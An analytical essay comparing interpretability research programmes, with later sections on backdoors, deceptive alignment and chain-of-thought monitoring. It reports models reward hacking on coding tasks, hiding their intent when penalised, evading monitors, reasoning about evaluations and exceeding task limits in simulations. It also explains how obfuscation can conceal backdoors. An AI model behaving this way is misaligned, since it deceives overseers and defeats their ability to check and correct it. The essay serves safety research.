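Redwood Research's own explanations did not do very well. For a small network that checks whether brackets balance, the full explanation scored 72%, while less detailed versions scored 84% and 88%. Another explanation covered *induction*, in which a language model predicts B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this scored 35%. The researchers raised the score to 86% by adding several information routes that the simple account had left out.

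Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed the method, later described these negative results as its core contribution. The results led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards. He thinks nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that researchers should judge work on model internals by its results on practical tasks. DeepMind's team later adopted a similar view.

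Gao also thinks the scores are terrible, but he sees them as a reason to continue. He says the strongest measures researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to start with weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. He thinks the obstacle is partly social, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may get a result that looks no more impressive than an older one, and nobody wants to publish that.

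A high score can be misleading too. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1. The program's answer is always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, causal scrubbing replaces that number at random. The error stays at 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time, and rises to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Checking each input separately would reveal the mistake.

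A more basic limitation is that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same results on all the test data, even if they behave very differently elsewhere. The same post concludes that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". If a deceptive model never misbehaves on the data, an explanation that leaves out the deception can still score 100%.

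### Networks trained to be understandable

Gao and colleagues try to make networks easier to explain by training them differently. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they keep fewer weights as training goes on. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. The models are *transformers*, the standard architecture for language models, trained on Python code.

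The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else held at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss. When they instead removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed.

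One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An *attention head*, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

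Gao compares these results with a well-known circuit that other researchers found in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit performs *indirect object identification*, which means completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". By his account, it contained more than two dozen whole attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and did not cover the model's other main type of layer. He says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

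Gao's team also uses a slightly stricter test. The 2022 test replaced activations with their average over examples of the task, which keeps whatever those examples have in common. Gao's team averages over all the training data, which removes most of that shared information too. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody trained GPT-2 to be easy to understand. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that his methods could be extended to existing models.

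The best evidence that the team understood something comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10, so the researchers predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment also caused errors. The explanation thus predicted failures on inputs the researchers hadn't used to find it, which is the kind of benefit Gao hopes for.

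However, the team chose these three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple. Gao and colleagues also say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. A test that replaced the supposedly irrelevant activations with random real values was much harder to pass than one that replaced them with averages. For many tasks, activations that the explanation treated as equivalent were not interchangeable.

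Gao adds that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to understand than those in the circuits. But a later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models.

The method is impractical for frontier models because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Better software could reduce this gap, but chips are much faster at multiplying full blocks of numbers than scattered ones, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

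One team has tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The team suggests building a sparse partner that covers only an important part of a frontier model's behaviour, such as deception. That might be affordable, but it would not provide a full understanding of the model.

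### Whether anyone could hold so much detail

A commenter on Gao's post asked what full human understanding would mean. The commenter thinks the goal is unattainable if a person has to be able to answer any question about a model without help, because the model contains far more detail than a human can hold in mind. Gao could instead require only that a person can answer any particular question after studying the relevant parts of the model. But something elsewhere in the network might make the answer wrong, so a perfect answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere.

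The quotation-mark circuit has this problem on a small scale. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 make little difference on the task, but anyone claiming that the model always closes strings correctly would have to know what they do on every other input. The main components of the bracket circuit have many more connections, 283 in all.

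Gao could also settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, though not certain. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but networks often contain components that compensate when researchers remove another, and components that work against the behaviour in question. Both make it easy to misjudge what a component does. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call such a modest goal ambitious, but wanted most of this work to continue because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

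Another commenter thought ambitious work could stay useful for longer. Pragmatic methods tend to find a sign of misbehaviour and select against it, which may train models to misbehave without showing it. A developer who understood the cause could correct it directly, and that understanding might be harder to evade. This would be a major advantage, but it is still hypothetical. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits on models that were under no pressure to hide anything.

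### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC shares Gao's ambition, and *Returning to ARC* says the resemblance is closest for methods meant to be strong enough for developers to train against. But ARC thinks the ambitious camp has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partially understanding incredibly complex ones. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

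The difference affects when each side would consider an explanation finished. In a network with 432 parameters, ARC's researchers worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 internal neurons compute. They still call the explanation incomplete, mainly because they haven't been able to turn it into a good enough estimate of the network's accuracy. Similarly, a person can follow Gao's description of the quotation-mark circuit but can't use it to calculate, without running the model, how often the model will choose the right mark.

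Causal scrubbing shares features with both approaches. ARC's work strongly influenced it, and much of Redwood Research's interest was in uses where an algorithm works with explanations that no human or AI understands. For example, an algorithm might compare the explanations of why a trusted and an untrusted model take similar actions, and detect deception from a difference in their structure. But the test relies on resampled data, so a good score wouldn't count as mechanistic evidence in ARC's sense.

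ARC's explanations don't need a human reader, so the limits of human memory don't count against them. But developers can only use an estimator to answer questions they have specified. Someone who could read the explanation might notice a danger that nobody had thought to define, much as Gao's programmer opens the debugger and finds mistakes that no print statement was written to catch.

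## What each side counts as progress

ARC's 432-parameter network, M₁₆,₁₀, is small enough that explanations of it can be judged by every standard. It is part of AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks that ARC published in January 2026. Its task is to give the position of the second largest of ten numbers drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, and it is right 95.3% of the time.

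### Five neurons out of sixteen

The network is *recurrent*, meaning that it reads the numbers one at a time and uses the same weights at each step. It has 16 internal neurons. If h is the list of their current values and x is the next number, each step computes

new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x).

After the network processes the tenth number, a third set of weights, W_oh, turns h into ten scores, one for each position. The network outputs the position with the highest score. W_hh contains 256 weights, W_hi contains 16 and W_oh contains 160, for a total of 432.

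After rescaling the neurons, ARC noticed that a few of them take almost no input from the rest. Neurons 2 and 4 form one such group. At each step, neuron 2 becomes roughly the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is therefore roughly the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

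Neurons 7, 6 and 1 each measure how far the latest number falls below a maximum. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of all the numbers so far. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that, so ARC calls these *leave-one-out maximum* features. For example, suppose that the first four numbers are 0.5, 2.0, 1.2 and 1.7:

| Neuron | What it roughly computes | Value after 1.7 |
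|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest | 2.0 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | How far the latest number is below the maximum | 0.3 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out 2.0 | 0 |

Neuron 7 indicates that 1.7 is not the largest number so far, and neuron 1 indicates that it would be if 2.0 were absent, so 1.7 must be the second largest. ARC also built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums with 22 neurons and reaches 99% accuracy.

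### A finding or an unexplained network

Many interpretability researchers would count these features as a finding. The features have clear meanings, fit together, and suggest how a network could do the task. The evidence for them is also stronger than usual, because ARC deduced them from the weights instead of inferring them from sample inputs.

ARC still counts the network as unexplained because the features don't account for its 95.3% accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so the same approach doesn't work on them. ARC also ignored small approximation errors, which matter more in the more complicated neurons. The handmade network doesn't explain the trained one, because ARC can't match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones. An explanation of the trained network would also have to account for the 4.7% of cases it gets wrong.

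A mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy has to be as close as an estimate from sampling that uses the same amount of computing. This is a demanding standard, because running the network on 100 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, and running it on 10,000 gives it to within about 0.2. Without any analysis, the natural estimate would be 10%, since there are ten positions to choose from. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo.

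DeepMind's team would probably not spend long on the accuracy, because it tries the simplest method first and anyone who needs the figure can run the network. But the team also accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task for understanding, and the features suggest one. The running maximum can't fall below zero, so the network might do worse when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive. If a test confirmed this, the team could reasonably count it as progress. The result would get ARC only a little closer to its estimate, because only 11 in 1,024 sequences have fewer than two positive numbers. Even if the network failed on all of them, they would account for less than a quarter of its errors.

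ARC got much further with M₄,₃, which has 32 parameters and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC had explained the 10-parameter M₂,₂ by checking its regions one by one. M₄,₃ has too many regions for that to count as an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which need different amounts of computing, and both roughly match the accuracy measured by sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it is for M₂,₂. It was also able to use what it learned to write a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

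### Attempts since January

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of M₁₆,₁₀ as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be right by luck, or because someone had already measured the answer. ARC therefore suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions.

Two people posted partial explanations in the comments on ARC's announcement. One described the signals reaching neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 in terms of the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. This description accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those signals, though only about 95% for some subsets. The commenter called it far from complete by ARC's standards.

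The other, Keane, found that the network's internal state follows a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert its position along the spiral into an answer. A smaller adjustment helps the network distinguish the largest number from the second largest. Keane also found that the network scores 100% when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, so its errors must depend on the other eight.

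Someone replied to ask whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces the network to a series of linear calculations, but wasn't sure this was what the reply had requested. The follow-up described the network's dynamics in more detail but did not estimate its accuracy.

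Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* claimed complete success. According to a summary the commenter had an AI model write, a tool called ATLAS calculates the accuracy of M₁₆,₁₀ exactly from its weights, and the network errs only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close together to separate. The commenter kept the code private but offered to show it to ARC. Nobody in the discussion confirmed the result.

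The summary gives the same figure, 0.953019, for the calculated accuracy and the accuracy measured by sampling, which is a reason for doubt. An independent sample would need more than 100 billion sequences to be expected to agree to six decimal places. If both figures came from the same sequences, they would match automatically, and the method would still rely on sampling. The summary also doesn't report how the tool's error varies with computing time on noisy versions of M₁₆,₁₀, which the challenge requires.

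In the same discussion in August 2026, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone" for ARC, so he evidently didn't think anyone had done it. He added that ARC can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks. That seems to conflict with ARC's claims about M₂,₂ and M₄,₃, but he was probably thinking of general methods. ARC regards its manual analysis as a warm-up for an algorithm that could do the same for much larger networks.

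### Five measures and how they fail

ARC uses the first two measures below. Researchers who test circuits and sparse autoencoders use the next two, and DeepMind's team prefers the last.

| Measure | What it rewards | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error against compute | Accurate estimates that need little computing | Whether anyone learns why the network behaves as it does | Hide computation from the counter, or store answers in advance |
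| Bits of surprise | Short explanations that leave little unexplained | The value of true but intermediate steps | Leave convenient choices out of the count |
| Faithfulness under ablation | Circuits that account for a behaviour when other parts change | Rare failures, and mechanisms that differ only outside the test data | Choose replacements that are easy to pass |
| Reconstruction error | Dictionaries that reproduce activations from a few features | Whether the features explain or help with anything | Add features that reduce the error but mean nothing |
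| Proxy-task success | Methods that achieve something on a current model | Why they work, and whether they will work on later models | Exploit quirks of the task |

Error against compute looks like the hardest of these to game, but ARC has already had to defend it. In May 2026 it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests. Contestants receive networks with random weights and estimate their average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. According to AIcrowd, the score for each network is

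squared error × max(0.5, compute used / budget),

where lower is better. The minimum of 0.5 stops very cheap but inaccurate methods from winning.

ARC warned at the start that the program counting the operations was "definitely hackable", for example by changing numbers in memory. The first phase let contestants do some arithmetic outside the counter and counted the time it took against them. The second phase bans this, along with compiled code and anything else that computes without being counted. The final ranking will use new networks, so contestants gain nothing by tuning their methods to the public ones.

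The contest also showed that a low error doesn't have to come from a mechanistic method. ARC allowed any approach but strongly expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling. The best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then changed the networks from 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep to 1,024 wide and 16 deep, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This is reasonable if the aim is to develop those methods, but a win for them in the second phase would partly reflect the choice of network. Submissions close on 17 October.

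Ablation and patching scores are usually averages, which can hide failures. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes an unusually thorough patching test on networks with six internal units. The networks keep track of whether they have read an odd or even number of 1s. The researchers copied the values of some units from one run into another and checked whether the output followed the copied values. The networks were small enough to calculate the exact success rate over all 512 test cases, whereas researchers can't check every case for a large model. Even with every case checked, a success rate of 99% could include five cases that failed completely.

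Ablation also barely distinguishes between neurons in M₁₆,₁₀. Keane found that almost every ablation badly reduced accuracy, so the test would show that ARC's five neurons matter, but also that nearly all the others do.

The first commenter's figure of 99.2% is similar to a reconstruction score and is hard to interpret for the same reason. The network often must compare nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the description could change the answer in the cases that determine the accuracy. DeepMind's team had the same difficulty judging how much a lower error mattered for its sparse autoencoders.

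### Whether proxy tasks crowd out understanding

DeepMind's team learned more about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by testing them on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would be easier to interpret and would therefore work better on unfamiliar data. This was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget particular knowledge. They were more useful for discovery, such as finding features that represent whether a model knows facts about a person. The team decided that this didn't justify the amount of research the field was putting into them.

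Critics of the pragmatic approach would see a danger in that decision. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh describes two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for improving a chosen metric. Someone who studies a model's internals does extra work but then competes on the second scoreboard against people who used simpler methods. Yogesh expects that over time only research that wins this competition will continue, and that people will stop asking separately whether it taught anyone anything.

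Yogesh's main example is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic presented in May 2026. Anthropic trained Claude to translate activations into ordinary text. Its researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the translating model might describe something the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh concludes that the method fails to explain how the model works and may fail as a safety tool, because a monitor could report reasoning that never happened.

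The example shows that an output can look useful but be poor evidence about a mechanism. It doesn't show that proxy tasks caused the problem, and Yogesh gives no figures on which research has stopped. The history of SAEs also complicates the argument, because it suggests researchers can lose sight of understanding whether they are scored on proxy tasks or reconstruction error. Reconstruction error was supposed to track understanding, but DeepMind's team spent months improving it and learned little. The team changed its mind only when it tried practical tasks.

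DeepMind's team itself gives a related warning in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It cites *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Its example is a lie detector that only notices when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. It could score very well on a test made up of such cases and still miss real strategic deception.

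As a remedy, the team advises researchers to look regularly for flaws in their own results. They should ask how the proxy could diverge from what they care about, what they would miss by looking only at that number, and what happens on different data. They should also keep checking the proxy against the North Star, the larger goal behind the task, and replace the proxy if it no longer tracks that goal. Where even the best available proxies are very limited, the team usually recommends waiting until models are capable enough to provide better ones.

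This should catch many ordinary mistakes, including the one in the lie-detector example if someone thinks to test the detector on lies the model doesn't announce. It is less likely to catch failures that nobody can produce on demand. The North Star also usually concerns future models, so researchers can't measure it and have to judge whether the proxy still tracks it.

### Whether ARC's measure is too remote

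ARC's contest produces precise measurements, but on networks that nobody would deploy. ARC's paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its method has good guarantees only at the very start of training, when the weights are still random, and would not work well throughout training. ARC also says its methods break down as networks get deeper. A network with random weights has no learned goal to hide, so it can't be used to test the part of the problem that worries ARC most.

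In DeepMind's terms, the contest is a proxy task, so the team's test for a good one applies: whether success would make someone believe that ARC was closer to its goal. A person who doubts that anyone can describe the structure in trained networks would have little reason to change their mind after a win on random ones. A solution to M₁₆,₁₀ should persuade them more, because training produced that network. ARC is betting that it can first find good methods for random networks and then adapt them to each step of training.

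ARC argues that researchers can't skip the small networks. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so someone who can't explain a network of a few hundred parameters trained on one such task has little hope of fully explaining a model with billions. This is a good argument against researchers who want to fully understand language models but haven't done so for small networks. It is weaker against DeepMind's team, which has given up on full understanding and doesn't need it to find a useful steering vector.

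ARC's stronger reply is that a precise standard makes it easier to see when an explanation fails. Christiano says that no other approach in mechanistic interpretability can handle the AlgZoo models either, but that ARC at least has a fairly precise idea of what it means by "explain", so it is obvious that the work isn't finished. A precise score also lets researchers, and AI systems working for them, improve a method step by step.

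ARC has also given up the option of treating some facts as inexplicable. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher who had become very sceptical of the programme asked where ARC would draw the line between facts that need an explanation and facts that a model has just picked up from its data. ARC had been willing to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. But then it was unclear why "the model tells the truth" shouldn't also count as inexplicable, which would let an explanation assume that the model was honest.

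In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC no longer believes this. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from the outside world. On this view, if a chess program plays a known opponent, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. If ARC can't, it can no longer explain the failure by saying that the queen's value is a brute fact. The researcher described the new position as bolder and "more falsifiable", and thought that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail in well-defined settings like these.

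Christiano estimates that ARC has a significant chance of discovering a failure within 6 to 12 months, which would be between February and August 2027. He also says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. But these statements don't specify a result that would make ARC give up the whole programme. Under the matching sampling principle, a good estimator exists, so failing to find one can't strictly refute the principle. The missing definition of "mechanistic" is a further obstacle to refuting it. ARC's bet is therefore falsifiable mainly in the practical sense that everyone could see its methods continue to perform worse than sampling.

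DeepMind's individual projects can fail much sooner, since the team aims to look for an objective test after about two weeks of exploration. More broadly, the team expects success on a series of proxy tasks to help with much more capable models, but it can't test that directly until those models exist.

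## Whether a model's internals will mislead the people who read them

Nobody trained the AlgZoo networks to hide anything, so the only difficulty in explaining one is its complexity. ARC sets a higher standard because future networks might also mislead the people who study them, in any of several ways.

A capable model might learn from the interpretability papers in its training data that developers read activations and written reasoning. It could then try to keep incriminating information out of both, but it would need a motive to hide something and enough control over its own computation to do so.

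Training can have the same effect on a model that has no information about inspection. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception in its activations. Training can reduce the penalty by stopping the deception, or by changing the activations so that the model still deceives people but the probe no longer detects it.

A network can also be hard to read when nothing in its training rewarded concealment. Superposition, for instance, spreads a feature over many neurons even in networks that were never trained against a detector. A dangerous mechanism could go unnoticed in such a network by accident.

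The remedies differ too. Developers can remove the pressure to evade a probe by never training against it, but a scheming model may still hide its aims, and an illegible network will be no easier to understand.

### Programs that nobody can unscramble

ARC's doubts about reading finished weights come from cryptography. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* is an efficient algorithm that scrambles a program without changing its outputs. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which one a scrambled version came from. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

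By itself, this only hides differences that don't affect what a program does. But safety researchers worry about a model that behaves differently on a few inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) showed that scrambling can hide that kind of difference too.

They studied *backdoors*, which are changes that make a model behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. In their game between an attacker and a defender, every function takes a string of bits, outputs 0 or 1, and belongs to an agreed class, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

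1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw as many other inputs as it has time for. It would win half the time by guessing. A class of functions is *defendable* if the defender has a strategy that wins almost every time, even when the attacker knows the strategy.

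The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original, leaving the defender no way to tell which was backdoored.

The defender also has an easier job than a developer who wants to clear a model before release, because it judges only one input at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone can detect. Judging inputs as they arrive can still be enough if developers can intervene before the model acts.

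### When the defender can win

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the class's *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a quantity proportional to d × ε, or one half if that is larger.

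The winning strategy is to train many new functions on examples labelled by the suspect function, then have them vote on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender declares a backdoor. Suppose that d is a million and that f* differs from f on one input in a billion. The defender can train each new function on 200 million examples. Those examples have less than a 20% chance of including an input where f and f* differ, so most of the new functions learn to imitate f. With enough new functions, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

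The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples, the class also has a fast defence. Some classes have a fast defence but no fast learning algorithm, although the example used to prove this is artificial.

If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, there is no fast defence for general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs depend on a secret key and look random to anyone without it. The original f is a scrambled version of this function. To build f*, the attacker changes the key so that it works for every input except x*, hard-codes the wrong output for x*, and scrambles the result.

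The scrambling hides that x* gets special treatment. Even a defender who suspected x* would need to know whether its output was correct, and without the original key the correct output looks like a random bit. So an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, although f and f* differ on a single input.

The result for *decision trees* is much more hopeful. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth 30 receives about one input in a billion. When a backdoor changes few enough outputs, its trigger must reach a very deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger rarely reaches one in the original, so it usually reaches one in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches depth 30 or beyond, which in a tree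 with 1,000 leaves is fewer than one random input in a million.

This defence takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it *mechanistic* because it is based on how the tree reached its output, not on a comparison with other outputs. They hope to find such defences for richer classes, but have few examples.

A backdoor can be hard to see even when no cryptography hides it. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input, written so that every gate receives every possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. Checking the gates for unusual patterns therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor. In a simpler version of the same formula, one part is almost never active, which makes the backdoor obvious. A defender might therefore have to rewrite the formula before looking for anything unusual.

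### Gradient descent is not a cryptographer

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* matches the game to the problem that motivated it:

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original function | A model that behaves well everywhere |
| Backdoored function | A model that behaves well only while it seems to be in training |
| Trigger | An input that suggests training is over |
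| Distribution of inputs | The training inputs |
| Attacker | The training process |

ARC concludes that the voting strategy behind the hopeful theorem about unlimited computing power exploits a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deception. A deceptive model should meet the theorem's requirement that ε be small, because training would probably remove the deception if the two models differed on many training inputs. But the voting strategy works because a random trigger is unlikely to appear among the examples, and a deceptive model's trigger isn't random. It depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training. Training fresh copies might also produce deception again, for whatever reason it arose the first time.

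The theorem about circuits doesn't apply directly to trained networks either, because its attacker writes a program with a secret key and deliberately scrambles it. Gradient descent makes many small changes that tend to reduce the loss, and it is very unlikely to produce anything so precise. An AI that encrypted its thoughts, as a commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* warned one might, would also need a way to compute with them, and training would have to build that too.

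ARC finds it much more plausible that training scrambles networks in an informal sense, since researchers still can't read most of them. This claim is weaker than the theorem, because a network that is merely messy might become readable with better tools, while nobody can efficiently unscramble a properly obfuscated program. The theorem is good evidence that no efficient method can read every possible set of weights, but we can infer little from it about the weights that training produces.

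The proof does suggest a remedy, since a defender who had the original key could calculate the correct output for x* and spot the backdoor immediately. Developers are better placed than the defender in the proof because they can keep the training data, the random seed and every intermediate version of the model. Any hidden computation has to enter the weights during some series of updates that they could have watched.

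This is why ARC's pipeline records structure during training. Winer believes that probes need such monitoring if they are to be impossible for an adversary to fool. The aim is to give an overseer all the knowledge the model gains in training. He accepts a very loose comparison with training a second model that developers know to be honest.

But a full record of training doesn't show what to look for in it. ARC says only that watching training could "perhaps" make detection feasible in the worst case, and suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation. Relying on such a record could also be impractical for companies, which often build a new model by training an old one further. If nobody recorded the necessary advice the first time, they might have to start again from random weights.

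### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Most of the evidence from real models concerns their chains of thought. These should be easier to monitor than activations because models write them in ordinary language.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that its models often cheated on programming tasks and openly planned to in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second language model could read this reasoning and flag the cheating. When OpenAI penalised models for such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models began to hide their intent. This didn't require long-term goals, only an ordinary penalty. Optimisation can also defeat detectors that read activations.

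In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card reports a "substantial decrease" from previous models in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitors did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

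OpenAI also tested whether models could alter their chains of thought when instructed to. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When researchers told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, it sometimes wrote much less. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only calls to software tools.

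These results show that Astra can evade monitoring, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, describes the model as more likely to conceal its reasoning intentionally, but doesn't mention that it was told to evade monitoring. He adds that Astra could not yet conceal its reasoning consistently on more complicated problems.

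Some of the evidence is closer to what ARC fears. Financial Express reports that the tests also found examples of a model reasoning about how researchers were evaluating it and acting in ways that could undermine the result, though it doesn't say how often this happened. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that when Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in simulations, it had often recognised the task's limits in its reasoning, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have had some warning.

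Much of the decline seems to have been unintended. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers attributed the change from GPT-5 to Astra partly to greater ability and partly to architecture, training methods and the cost of long reasoning. A more capable model can solve a problem in fewer written steps, which leaves less for a monitor to read. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so the 60.9% figure is only an indirect measure of risk.

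Astra also uses a *looped transformer*, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than that other companies would follow its precedent and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

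Models are also getting better at recognising tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did. A later model showed more awareness of evaluation than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring in some tests, according to the OpenAI system card that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning to be of little value in the cases that matter most, soon if not already. But he thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

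There is strong evidence that training against a detector can make it misleading, and that models can become harder to monitor as a side effect of other choices. The evidence that models hide things for their own reasons is weaker. None of these results measure how well a model can control its activations, which may be much harder than controlling its text. That ability will matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and OpenAI is already investigating activation monitoring.

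### Keeping detectors out of training

The simplest response to training pressure is to avoid training against the detector. OpenAI recommended in 2025 that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. A company can still show users a cleaned-up version by having a separate model summarise the reasoning, without changing the original. Developers could also protect probes and sparse autoencoders by not training against them.

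Developers can also reserve some tools for auditing. They might use one probe during training and a different method for the final check, so that training never adapts directly to the method used in that check. Using several tools helps further if they fail in different cases.

Developers who act on an audit still select, to some extent, for models that pass it. If the audit finds a problem, they will change the training and audit the next version, and they may repeat this until a model passes. *Returning to ARC* calls this kind of trial and error "grad student descent". Christiano worries that it can reinforce a shift towards looking aligned, much as gradient descent can.

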